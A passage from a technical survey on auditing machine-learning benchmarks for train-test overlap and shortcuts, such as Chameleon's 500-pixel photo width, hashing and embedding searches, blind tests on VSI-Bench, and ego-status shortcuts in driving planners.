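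Other developers now process both classes in the same way. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every image with the same JPEG procedure and quantisation tables. *AIGI-26* (2026) also gives photographs and generated images the same eight sizes and removes the metadata. Even after these steps, the images may differ in how many times they have been compressed. If a photograph starts as a JPEG and a generated image as a PNG, saving both as JPEGs compresses the photograph twice and the generated image once. Grommelt and colleagues warn that double compression introduces another difference.

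### Chameleon: photographs 500 pixels wide

Chameleon is a test set meant to be harder and more realistic than GenImage. Yan, Li and colleagues (*A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*, 2024) collected generated images from online art communities and kept only those that two annotators had both mistaken for photographs. They found the photographs by searching photography sites with the same query words, so that both classes would show similar subjects. The set contains 11,170 generated images and 14,863 photographs.

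Pandey found in a November 2026 audit that every photograph in Chameleon is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one generated image is. Labeling every image of any other width as generated therefore catches 99.99% of the generated images with no false positives. Height separates the classes almost as well. Aspect ratio is also predictive, with an AUC of 0.887, because most of the photographs are landscape and the typical generated image is portrait.

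The released photographs do not fit the published description either. Yan and colleagues wrote that they had discarded images smaller than 448×448 pixels, but 57.3% of the photographs have a side shorter than 448 pixels. Perhaps someone saved the website's fixed-width previews instead of the originals, though Pandey could not confirm this.

Compression barely distinguishes photographs from generated images in Chameleon. All the photographs and most of the generated images are JPEG files at quality 75, and a classifier given only the format and quantisation table reached an AUC of 0.535. Chameleon would therefore have passed a check for the GenImage fault. Pandey noticed the width leak only while sorting images by size for another experiment.

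### Separating the lost cue from the extra processing

To find out how much detectors rely on image size, Pandey made a size-matched version of Chameleon. A program gives each generated image the dimensions of a randomly chosen photograph by cropping it to the photograph's shape and resizing it to 500 pixels wide, then saves it as a JPEG at quality 75. The photographs are unchanged.

This removes the size cue, but it also puts every generated image through another round of resizing and compression, which can erase the traces that a detector legitimately looks for. A drop in score could come from either change. Pandey therefore added a processing-only control, in which each generated image undergoes the same degree of resizing and the same compression but keeps its own shape and full content. All three versions contain the same photographs and the same generated pictures, so

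cost of processing = original score − control score,

cost of losing the cue = control score − size-matched score.

The score is the share of generated images a detector catches when its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of photographs. SimLBR is a small classifier trained on 162,000 generated images. It works on embeddings from DINOv3, a general vision encoder, which is a network that turns images into embeddings for many different tasks. Déjà VAE-P compares an image with its autoencoder copy, and RIGID measures how much the embedding moves when noise is added. The control scores follow from the losses Pandey reports:

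| Detector | Original | Processing-only control | Size-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLBR | 84.0% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| Déjà VAE-P | 49.2% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| RIGID | 29.5% | 18.6% | 15.0% |

Across the detectors in this comparison, processing lowered scores by about 5 to 11 points, and removing the size cue lowered them by at most 4. One detector outside the table gained 2.6 points without the cue. A reader who compared only the first and last columns would attribute 8.2 points of SimLBR's score to the size cue, which accounts for only 2.4. Those 2.4 points also include the effect of cropping, because matching the shapes reduced a typical generated image to 66% of its area.

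A benchmark can therefore be solvable by a shortcut that the tested detectors hardly use. These detectors resize or crop every picture to a fixed square before analysing it, which hides the original width. They also did not train on Chameleon, so they could not learn that its photographs are 500 pixels wide. Their scores are still mostly valid, but a later detector's score might not be if it reads image dimensions or trains on pictures collected in the same way.

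### Synthbuster: two ways to match sizes

Synthbuster contains 1,000 images from each of nine generators, made from descriptions of photographs in RAISE. The photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide and the generated images range from 256×256 to 2,688×1,536 pixels, so Pandey had to match their sizes before comparing detectors. One method shrinks each photograph to the size of its generated counterpart. The other crops the middle of the photograph to that size.

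Pandey compared SimLBR with Déjà VAE-I, a detector trained only on photographs and their autoencoder copies. The figures are the share of generated images caught:

| Photographs | Déjà VAE-I | SimLBR | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk | 84.5% | 80.3% | +4.4 points (1.9 to 7.1) |
| Cropped | 68.2% | 77.9% | −9.7 points (−13.2 to −6.1) |

Both rows use the same generated images and trained detectors, but the photographs affect the result because they set the threshold. If a detector scores cropped photographs more like generated images, the threshold must be stricter to keep false alarms at 5%, and the detector then misses more generated images. Déjà VAE-I is sensitive to resizing in this way. Among the shrunk photographs, it scored those that had shrunk least slightly more like generated images.

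Neither method is neutral, because shrinking gives all the photographs a processing step that the generated images never had, and cropping keeps the camera's pixels but shows only a small part of each scene. Pandey planned the comparison with shrunk photographs in advance and added the cropped ones after seeing the result. Without the cropped photographs, the result would have counted as a clear win for Déjà VAE-I. Pandey now makes no claim that either detector is better on Synthbuster, and recommends that such benchmarks report results from more than one way of matching.

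The averages also hide differences between generators. Under both methods, Déjà VAE-I was more than 50 points ahead on images from Adobe Firefly and at least 37 points behind on images from DALL·E 3. Choosing different generators could have reversed the ranking as easily as treating the photographs differently.

### Why general vision encoders retain these traces

Many detectors, including SimLBR, rely on general vision encoders. The experiments on recovering camera and compression properties from embeddings showed that these encoders retain traces of both, and the traces can affect which images an encoder treats as similar. In the same study, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a recent smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each picture to search for its counterpart. The search succeeded less often when the other pictures in the collection came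 from the query's type of camera rather than the counterpart's. For one encoder, the success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

Stojnić and colleagues attribute the traces to weak associations in the training data. The association between JPEG settings and classes is 0.067 in a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes and 0.047 in the usual version. Networks trained on the larger version retained more information about compression and cameras, and their predictions depended on it more. The two versions also differ in size and content, so this comparison alone cannot show that the association is the cause.

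Their experiment with artificially assigned JPEG settings is better evidence, because the photographs and classes stayed the same. As the association between settings and classes grew stronger, the network became better at identifying the settings. It also became better at identifying the degree of resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. When JPEG settings were assigned at random, the network could barely identify them and did worse than one trained on ordinary ImageNet. The weak natural association may therefore be enough for a network to learn these traces. But random recompression also trains the network to ignore compression, which could explain part of the difference.

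Camera settings are associated with content too. In LAION, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on three equally sized subsets of LAION in which the association between camera settings and caption topics was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The stronger the association, the more the camera type interfered with matching pictures of the same object, and the less accurately the encoder recognised ImageNet classes.

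The same sensitivity can help a network detect generated images. Networks trained on images whose JPEG settings were strongly linked to their class did better at this task than one trained on ordinary ImageNet, which averaged only 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score is therefore harder to interpret, because an encoder sensitive to fine pixel patterns can respond to traces left by the generator or to a difference in how the real and generated images were saved.

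In ordinary classification, these traces appear to affect predictions only modestly. Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by its most similar training images under two extreme arrangements. In one, only training images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes did. The accuracy of a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet differed by 2.7 points between the two, and by 4.2 points when the same test was run with resizing. Real collections are far less extreme, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

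Training with blurred, recoloured and greyscale versions of the images cut the JPEG difference to 1.4 points. An added layer trained to hide JPEG settings cut it to 0.8. Using both measures cut it to 0.3 but also lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.2% to 76.5%.

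## How to find overlap between two splits

An overlap audit counts the test images that have a counterpart in the training data. No single method finds every kind of counterpart, so an auditor should begin with the cheapest and most certain checks:

1. Compare identifiers, such as video names, patient numbers, coordinates and source web pages.
2. Compare hashes of the files and of the decoded pixels to find exact copies.
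3. Compare perceptual hashes to find resized or recompressed copies.
4. Search for each test image's nearest training images by embedding to find more heavily altered copies.
5. Inspect the candidate pairs by eye.
6. Merge linked pairs into groups.
7. Count the test images whose group also contains a training image.

### Identifiers

Identifiers can link images that look nothing alike, but they often disappear when people copy and merge datasets. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited brain-tumour scans on Kaggle that had lost their patient numbers. They recovered the numbers by matching the scans to an older release. Of the test images they could trace, 95.5% came from a patient who also had images in the training set. A search for duplicate images had flagged only 28.8% of the test set.

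The older release stores each image column by column, so a program that reads it row by row produces transposed images that match nothing. An auditor who finds no matches should therefore add a few known copies and check that the program finds them.

Source web pages can also serve as identifiers. Lobandi and colleagues removed training images that came from the same web page as a test image, which their near-duplicate search had missed. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points, though some of the drop may come from having less training data.

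### Exact hashes

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number. Identical files have the same hash, and changing one bit produces a completely different one, so looking for repeated hashes finds exact copies, even among millions of files.

A file hash also depends on data outside the picture, such as a date in the header. Hashing the decoded pixels avoids this. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) hashes each scan's pixels, dimensions and number format, but not patient numbers or labels.

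The amount of overlap found between two splits can depend on whether the check compares source files or the images made from them. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited ten benchmarks that present malicious programs as images, most of them by treating each byte as a shade of grey and wrapping the bytes into rows. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate contain the same code and can therefore produce the same image. In the benchmark MalNet-Tiny, no app file appears twice, yet 14.9% of the test images are pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image.

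### Perceptual hashes

Saving a picture again as a JPEG changes its pixels and defeats both kinds of exact hash. A perceptual hash is designed to stay nearly the same after such changes. The simplest kind, the average hash, shrinks the image to a few grey pixels and records a 1 for each pixel brighter than the mean and a 0 for the others. With only four pixels, it works like this:

| Image | Top row | Bottom row | Mean | Hash |
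|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 50 | 180, 30 | 115 | 1010 |
| Brightened copy | 220, 70 | 200, 50 | 135 | 1010 |
| Mirrored copy | 50, 200 | 30, 180 | 115 | 0101 |
| Unrelated, almost blank image | 101, 99 | 102, 98 | 100 | 1010 |

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. Here the brightened copy and the unrelated image are both at distance 0 from the original, while the mirrored copy is at the maximum distance of 4.

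The more common pHash describes a shrunken image as a weighted sum of wave patterns, much as JPEG describes a block. It keeps the 64 weights for the coarsest patterns and records which exceed their mean. Compression and small changes in brightness barely affect these weights, but rotating or mirroring the image changes them. Adimoolam and colleagues therefore also hashed rotated and mirrored versions of each satellite tile. On another aerial dataset, their few matches were false matches between featureless tiles of water or grass, the same problem as with the almost blank image in the table.

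They also compared the two hashes on 10,000 tiles, about three-quarters of which belonged to planted groups of copies. pHash missed 2 of these tiles and had no false positives, while the average hash missed 218 and had 664 false positives. The planted copies were all exact, rotated or mirrored, so the test does not show how well either hash detects cropped copies.

Overlap is harder to find in medical scans because they all show the same anatomy in nearly the same position. Vangala and colleagues tried a difference hash, which records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour, and counted two images as a match if their hashes differed in at most 5 of 64 bits. This method flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray dataset where stricter checks had found no duplicates.

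They switched to correlating the pixels of 64×64 greyscale versions, which gives 1 for two copies of an image even if one is brighter or has more contrast. In both the X-ray and the brain dataset, the typical test image had a correlation of about 0.9 with its best match, but only the brain dataset also had a cluster of matches close to 1. Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.995 reduced the number of flagged brain images only from 460 to 432. This small change suggests a clear gap between copies and lookalikes, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

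Larson and Leach counted two images as a match if their pHash distance was at most 4, and they checked this threshold in two ways. On five of the seven benchmarks they later used for training, at most 0.15% of matched pairs had different labels. This check would miss a false match between two programs of the same family, so for one benchmark they also compared the program files with a separate measure. The median difference on that measure was 4 or less for matched pairs and 280 for other pairs from the same family.

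A threshold that works for one type of image may fail for another. Larson and Leach also tested images that show how often each pair of bytes occurs in a program. Of these, 41.8% of image pairs with identical pHashes came from different malware families, compared with 2.3% for ordinary images of the same programs.

### Embedding search and its thresholds

Cropping moves everything in a picture, which can change a perceptual hash a great deal but often changes an embedding only slightly. Auditors usually compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

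cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Ramos and colleagues compared three networks for finding altered copies of images: CLIP, a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images. They cropped, rotated, blurred, shrank or recoloured 5,000 Flickr30k photographs, then searched all 31,783 photographs in the dataset for the originals. All three networks found every original when the query was unaltered. CLIP performed well on crops, mirroring and shrinking. DINOv2 performed best on colour changes but worse on crops and rotations, which are more common when images spread between datasets. The researchers chose CLIP, partly because LAION already includes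 CLIP embeddings.

Every test image has a nearest neighbour, so an auditor also needs a threshold for calling it a copy. Ramos and colleagues used 0.98 for identical images and 0.95 for near-identical ones:

| Threshold | Unaltered copies caught | Altered copies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100% | 8% | None |
| 0.95 | 100% | 16% | At most 2 in 10 million pairs |

These thresholds miss most altered copies, so the leakage rates they produce are lower bounds on the true rates, provided that false matches are rare. Dividing a rate by 0.16 would not give the true rate, because the altered photographs included extreme changes, such as inverted colours and 45-degree rotations, that are probably uncommon on the web.

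A low false-alarm rate on a small collection also doesn't show that false matches will be rare in a large one. LAION has 407 million images, so 2 false alarms in 10 million pairs would produce an average of about 80 false matches per test image. The actual rate must be far lower, since most test images had no match at all.

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) sets its similarity threshold for flagging pairs using the collection it searches, 1.85 million images from medical articles. The researchers took 5,000 of these images, measured the cosine similarity between each one and its nearest neighbour in the rest, and chose the threshold that only 1% passed. The thresholds were 0.982 for one network and 0.985 for another. The search could still match the same view of two different patients, so the researchers inspected the flagged pairs by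 eye.

### Inspecting pairs by eye

Barz and Denzler relied more on inspection than on a threshold. They trained a small network on the CIFAR training images, including altered versions, so that its embeddings would suit tiny images and change little between copies. Even with these embeddings, a threshold alone would have produced many false matches, so an annotator inspected the pairs from most to least similar, viewing the two images beside a map of their pixel differences.

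The rule of stopping after 20 non-matches in a row can end a search too early. If 10% of the remaining pairs were duplicates, the next 20 would all be non-matches 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and a long search has many chances to hit such a run.

Checking a random sample of the uninspected pairs would give a better estimate of how many duplicates the search missed. If 300 such pairs contain no duplicates, the share of duplicates among the rest is probably below 1%. With 9,000 pairs left, there could still be up to 90 duplicates.

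Automatic screening can also miss overlap. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* compared thumbnails to narrow about 4.69 million pairs of scans to 33,432 candidates, none of which proved to be a close match between two patients. It did not measure how many altered copies the thumbnail stage would miss, so some could remain.

### Datamodels

A similarity search finds training images that look like a test image. Datamodels, the method Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and Functional Map of the World, instead find training images whose presence changes the prediction for it. Each network trains on a random half of the training set. For each test image, the researchers recorded every network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They then fitted the equation

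margin ≈ θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ,

where zⱼ is 1 if training image j was in that network's half and 0 if it was not. A large positive θⱼ means that networks trained with image j tended to be more confident in the right answer. The ten training images with the largest values become the candidates for inspection.

The size of the random subsets affects what this method finds. If a test photograph has five copies in the training set, a random half of the set contains at least one of them 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), so adding another makes little difference and each copy gets a small θ. A random tenth contains none of them 59% of the time (0.9⁵), which makes each copy's effect easier to detect. Ilyas and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image whose near-duplicates were found using random tenths but not random halves, though larger subsets worked better for some other images.

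Datamodels found nearby places in Functional Map of the World more often than an embedding search did, but they required training 150,000 networks for that dataset and 300,000 for CIFAR-10. At 17 seconds per network, training the CIFAR-10 networks alone would take about a week on a machine with eight GPUs, so the method is practical only for small datasets.

### Testing driving footage by adding leaks

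Babu, Pandey and colleagues, in *D-LeDe* (2025), propose testing driving datasets for leakage by retraining an object detector instead of searching for matching images. They replace some of the training images with copies of 10% of the test images, retrain the detector, and then do the same with 20%. If the score rises by 5% or less at each step, they conclude that the original split already had leakage.

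They based this rule on Cirrus, a dataset of seven driving sequences from Silicon Valley, five for training and two for testing. Mean average precision rose by 22% at the first step and 14% at the second. On KITTI, which they split by file number, it rose by 0.5% and 1.2%.

The small gains on KITTI are weak evidence of leakage. The detector started at 0.852 and reached only 0.921 with every test image in training, so there was little room for improvement. A clean dataset of unrelated photographs might fail the test too, because each leaked photograph would mainly improve results on that photograph. On Cirrus, a leaked frame probably also improved results on other frames from the same drive.

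The pHash comparison is more convincing. In KITTI, 851 pairs of training and test images had identical hashes (distance 0), while the closest pair in Cirrus was at distance 4. The file numbers in one of the KITTI pairs were almost 4,000 apart, so splitting by file number had not kept similar frames together.

### One place from two directions

Suppose a car with cameras all around it drives north through a junction and later returns south. The front camera records a church on the first drive and a petrol station on the second, while the rear camera records the church on the way back. A search that compares only front-camera images is unlikely to match the two drives, but a mapping network receives images from all the cameras, so it could recognise the junction. Comparing the drives' coordinates would find the overlap.

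A similarity search can also match different objects that look alike, such as two hard drives of the same model on white backgrounds. Confirming that two pictures show the same drive requires other evidence, such as its serial number.

### Merging pairs into groups

If image A matches B and B matches C, merging the matched pairs puts all three in one group, even if A and C do not match directly. Suppose an audit covers training images T1 to T3 and test images S1 to S5, and finds the matches T1–S1, S1–S2 and S3–S4. Merging gives two groups with more than one image, {T1, S1, S2} and {S3, S4}. S1 and S2 share a group with a training image, while S3 and S4 do not, so the leakage rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Counting only direct matches to training images would miss S2.

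Larson and Leach merged their malware images in this way. But in a large collection, long chains of matches can join images that have little in common. Lobandi and colleagues' first attempt put 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into one group. They then built each group around a central image and admitted only images within 6 bits of it, which reduced the largest group to 943 images.

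This stops the chains but can separate close matches. An image 6 bits from a centre joins its group, but a nearly identical image 7 bits away does not. Splitting the data by these groups can therefore still leave near-duplicates on both sides.

### Measuring the effect on the score

To see whether overlap affects accuracy, an auditor can sort the test images by similarity to their nearest training image and compare accuracy across the range. Similar accuracy throughout does not prove the benchmark is sound. When Vangala and colleagues deleted the 460 flagged brain images, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) fell by only 0.009. But most of the remaining images that they could trace still shared a patient with the training set, so the test set was leaky both before and after the deletion.

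A large accuracy gap between test images with and without a counterpart in the training set can also mislead, because the images with counterparts may be easier. Larson and Leach reduced this problem by giving each malware family the same weight in both groups. In five benchmarks, accuracy was still 5 to 33 points higher on images with a counterpart. The weighting doesn't correct for differences within a family, where programs with many near-copies may be easier to recognise than unusual ones.

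Retraining without the counterparts gives a more reliable answer if the test images stay the same. The auditor should replace the removed images with images from other groups, because copies of the remaining images are a poor substitute for new ones. In Larson and Leach's experiments, adding copies of training images made the training sets 1.2 to 2.3 times as large but changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points.

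When they kept one image per group and made a new split, ResNet50's accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on the same five benchmarks. They attribute the drop to the removal of test images that had a copy in the training set. But deduplication also changed the mix of images in the test set. A program with 100 near-identical images contributes about 20 test images in a random 80/20 split, and at most one after deduplication.

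Their control runs allow a comparison on the same test images. The last two columns below give accuracy on the deduplicated test set after training on equally large sets that contain repeated images. The difference is whether those sets could include counterparts of the test images. The third column is calculated from the differences they report:

| Benchmark | Drop after deduplication | Counterparts excluded | Counterparts allowed |
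|---|---|---|---|
| MaleVis | 6.1 points | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| MalNet-Tiny | 8.4 points | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| Virus-MNIST | 5.3 points | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| MOTIF | 10.5 points | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| AndroDex | 3.7 points | 92.6% | 93.9% |

Allowing test images to have counterparts in the training set changed accuracy by −0.3 to +1.2 points, within the margins of error. Much of the drop after deduplication may therefore come from no longer counting the same easy program many times. Counterparts could have a larger effect on the original test sets, because only some of the deduplicated test images had one in training. Measuring that effect would require keeping the random test set, removing its counterparts from the training set and retraining.

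## How to test whether a benchmark can be solved without the intended content

Some shortcuts, such as the 500-pixel width of every photograph in Chameleon, also work on unrelated images, so a search for overlap cannot find them. To look for one, an auditor removes the content the task is about, trains a simple classifier on what is left, and tests it on held-out images. A score above chance means something other than the intended content predicts the label.

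### File metadata

The cheapest version of the test uses no pixels at all:

1. Record each file's width, height, bytes per pixel, format, JPEG quantisation table, timestamp and camera model. Treat a missing entry as a value too, because one class may have lost its metadata.
2. Divide the images into five folds for cross-validation, keeping each group in a single fold.
3. Train and score a small classifier on these folds. Decision trees work well because they can single out one value, such as a width of 500.
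4. Repeat with each property alone to see which ones predict the label.
5. Shuffle the labels between groups, so that all the images in a group move together, and repeat the procedure many times.

The shuffled runs show how well the classifier scores when there is nothing to learn. That score is often higher than one divided by the number of classes. For example, if 90% of the images belong to one class, a classifier that always names that class is right 90% of the time. If the classifier scores higher with the real labels than in any of 99 shuffled runs, chance alone would produce that result in only about one in a hundred audits.

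Shuffling the labels also exposes badly built folds, as random labels did for the brain scans. If images from one recording session appear in both the training and test sets and share a date, the classifier can use the date to predict even a random label.

A property that predicts the label is not always a fault in the benchmark. Pandey ran metadata classifiers on Chameleon before and after matching the image sizes. After matching, every size-related property predicted the label no better than chance, but bytes per pixel still gave an AUC of 0.62. Detailed pictures need more bytes than plain ones, so this property partly measures content, and Pandey left it alone.

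### Background pixels in PlantVillage

PlantVillage contains 54,305 photographs of single leaves on grey or black backgrounds. Each of its 38 classes is a crop with a particular disease or a healthy crop, and published classifiers often exceed 98% accuracy. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) reduced every photograph to eight pixels, taken from the four corners and the middle of each side. A random forest classified 49.0% of the test photographs correctly from these pixels alone. The same procedure scored 11.7% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, where guessing gives about 10%.

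Noyan compares the 49.0% accuracy with the 2.6% expected from guessing at random among 38 classes. But the classes differ greatly in size, and always naming the largest, which contains about a tenth of the photographs, would score about 10%. The 49.0% is still far higher, though some of it may come from recognising individual photography sessions, since Noyan split the photographs at random, as earlier studies had.

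The baseline matters more for a second experiment, in which the forest received only a single measure of blur. It scored 11.7% using the blur of the whole photograph, 10.8% using the background's and 10.0% using the leaf's. Noyan concludes that cutting out the background does not remove the bias. That may be true, but these scores are close to what always guessing the largest class would achieve. A forest trained on shuffled labels would probably score lower, because it would spread its guesses over many classes, but Noyan did not run this test. Disease spots could also change how sharp a leaf appears, which would make its blur partly legitimate evidence.

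### Questions about videos, without the videos

VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how long the bed is. The usual check is a blind test, which gives a model the questions without the videos. *Cambrian-S* (2025) lists VSI-Bench among the benchmarks where visual input matters most on this test.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that a blind test should include training. They trained and tested Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, by five-fold cross-validation on each test set's questions and answers. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct option or, for numerical questions, partial credit for a close answer:

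| Benchmark | Blind, before training | Blind, after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU, multiple choice only | 34.2 | 33.6 |

An auditor needs to test a strong model without the visual input and without further training, and then run a second blind test with training, because each test can miss shortcuts that the other finds. Before training, the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench looks as sound as MMStar, whose developers selected questions that require the image. The two differ after training because a model can learn patterns in VSI-Bench's answers. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2", and its dishwashers average 90 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3 cm. Training adds nothing on MMMU, a set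 of exam questions with pictures, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the picture, probably from general knowledge.

Several questions can concern the same room, so the way questions are divided into folds also affects the score here. A random forest using features such as the average size of each type of object scored 43.0 with random folds and 38.8 when all the questions about a room stayed together. The language model's gain from training hardly changed, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Brown and colleagues also recommend checking that the classifier's inputs do not contain the answer. If they do not, shuffling the labels in the held-out fold should leave all of that fold's inputs unchanged.

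Models can learn these patterns without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, which answers questions about videos, on 10,000 questions made from the benchmark's templates but about other rooms. Its benchmark score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

### Later blind tests

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a series of such tests to 115 video benchmarks. On 35 of them, a model that saw no video came within five points of a reference model that did. For 17 of those 35, the answer options were enough, even without the question. Not all 35 have a strong shortcut, because on some the reference model scored close to chance. The share of benchmarks on which the model without video came within five points was 19% for those released up to 2024 and 34% for those released in 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest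 that the language models used to write questions for newer benchmarks may leave recurring patterns in the text.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result of a blind test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions about images without the images. It generally scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. A test that asks for a guess can therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

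A small text-only model trained on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, beat every image-reading model in the comparison on the held-out test and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. By contrast, the blind test in *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) gave 23.8% on four-option questions, slightly below chance. That is a good sign, but blind accuracy on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench was also close to 25% before training.

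### A car's path from its own motion

nuScenes is also a benchmark for planning, in which a network predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. The usual score is the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network without any camera or laser data. Given only the car's recent positions and headings, it had an average error of 0.97 m, compared with 1.03 m for UniAD, a planner that uses cameras. Adding speed, acceleration and a navigation command reduced the error to 0.29 m, below the 0.37 m of VAD, another camera-based planner.

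The navigation command leaks part of the answer. It is "left" or "right" if the driver moved more than 2 m to that side in the next three seconds, and "straight" otherwise. UniAD and VAD also received the command, so the leak does not explain why the small network did so well against them.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the experiment without the past positions, which they argue give an unfair advantage. The average errors were:

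| Method | Cameras | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the current speed | No | 0.83 m |
| Small network with speed, acceleration, turning rate and command | No | 0.35 m |
| VAD, with the car's motion | Yes | 0.37 m |
| UniAD, with the car's motion | Yes | 0.46 m |

A planner that always continues straight does well on nuScenes because 73.9% of the dataset is straight driving. A car's speed is a legitimate input for planning, but the score can hardly distinguish a planner that understands the street from one that cannot see it.

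Counting how often a predicted path crosses the edge of the road separates the models somewhat better. Li and colleagues found rates of 2.9% for the small network, 2.5% for VAD and 1.6% for UniAD. Collisions with other road users are too rare to be informative. In Zhai and colleagues' comparison, the gap between their network and VAD came from two or three of 4,819 test samples.

### Whether a particular model uses the shortcut

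A successful test proves that a shortcut exists, but other models may not use it. The detectors tested on Chameleon, for example, gained little from image size. Testing whether a particular model uses a shortcut requires changing that model's inputs. When Li and colleagues replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones, its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m, although it could no longer detect anything. Halving the speed value given to VAD raised the error to 3.19 m.

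The blank-image test is better evidence than the false-speed test, because a false speed would cause errors even in a planner that used its cameras well. VAD did make some use of its cameras, since its predicted paths crossed the edge of the road more often when the images were blank (3.7%, up from 2.5%).

*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) compares a network's results on the original photograph, the leaf alone and the background alone.

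Accuracy without images needs correcting for guessing. Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models from 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when the images were missing from six benchmarks. One of these benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, where a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that accuracy (50/70) by guessing at random. A model that can answer from the text may still use the image when it has one.

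### Shortcuts that a test can miss

A score at chance rules out only the cues that the classifier could use. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes artificial datasets in which a trivial pattern appears only when the classifier has the whole input. Suppose the answer to "Is there a dog?" is yes for bright pictures and no for dark ones, and the reverse is true for "Is there a cat?" If the two questions are asked equally often, and each is asked about as many bright pictures as dark ones, neither the question nor the brightness alone predicts the answer, but a model that uses both can always answer correctly without recognising either animal.

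Feng and colleagues found a similar problem in SNLI, a text benchmark that tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Researchers had labelled some of its items "hard" because a model that read only the second sentence got them wrong. Adding trivial patterns from the first sentence let such a model solve 15% of the hard items.

Blind tests also miss shortcuts within the video. VSI-Super, a successor to VSI-Bench, is meant to test whether a model can keep track of a space throughout very long videos. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) reports that a simple method built on a standard image-and-text encoder reproduces much of the best published performance without combining information over long periods.

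A second shortcut can remain after developers remove the first, as in the newer driving benchmark NAVSIM. Its developers filtered out scenes that a car could handle by keeping a constant velocity. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested the planner DrivoR on NAVSIM. It scored 93.7 out of 100 with cameras and 72.9 with only the car's motion and navigation command. When they gave the version without live cameras stored camera features from earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot, which contain the road layout but not the current traffic, its score rose to 91.1.

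Unlike the mapping networks on nuScenes, DrivoR does not seem to rely on memorising the test streets. On a later version of NAVSIM, its score in Pittsburgh with cameras was slightly higher after training without that city (42.7 against 39.0). NAVSIM apparently doesn't require models to react much to traffic over its four-second horizon. On Bench2Drive, which has longer simulated routes designed around encounters with other vehicles, replacing the cameras with memories lowered the score from 61.0 to 34.7.

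### Removing the shortcut

Developers can match the classes on the cue, as Pandey did with image size. For questions about images, they can pair each question with two similar pictures that require different answers, so that nobody can tell from the text alone which answer is correct. Brown and colleagues note that VQA v2, a 2017 benchmark, used this method.

A better solution is to collect all the classes from one source under the same conditions. For PlantVillage, that would have meant photographing healthy and diseased leaves of each crop on the same backgrounds, in random order and in the same sessions. Adding pictures from elsewhere can make the problem worse. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage in which 48% of the classes contain only laboratory photographs and 31% contain only field photographs, so the setting alone rules out many possible answers.

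When new data are too expensive, developers can delete the items that a model solves without the intended content. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. The score of the LLaVA-Video model trained on similar questions then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4.

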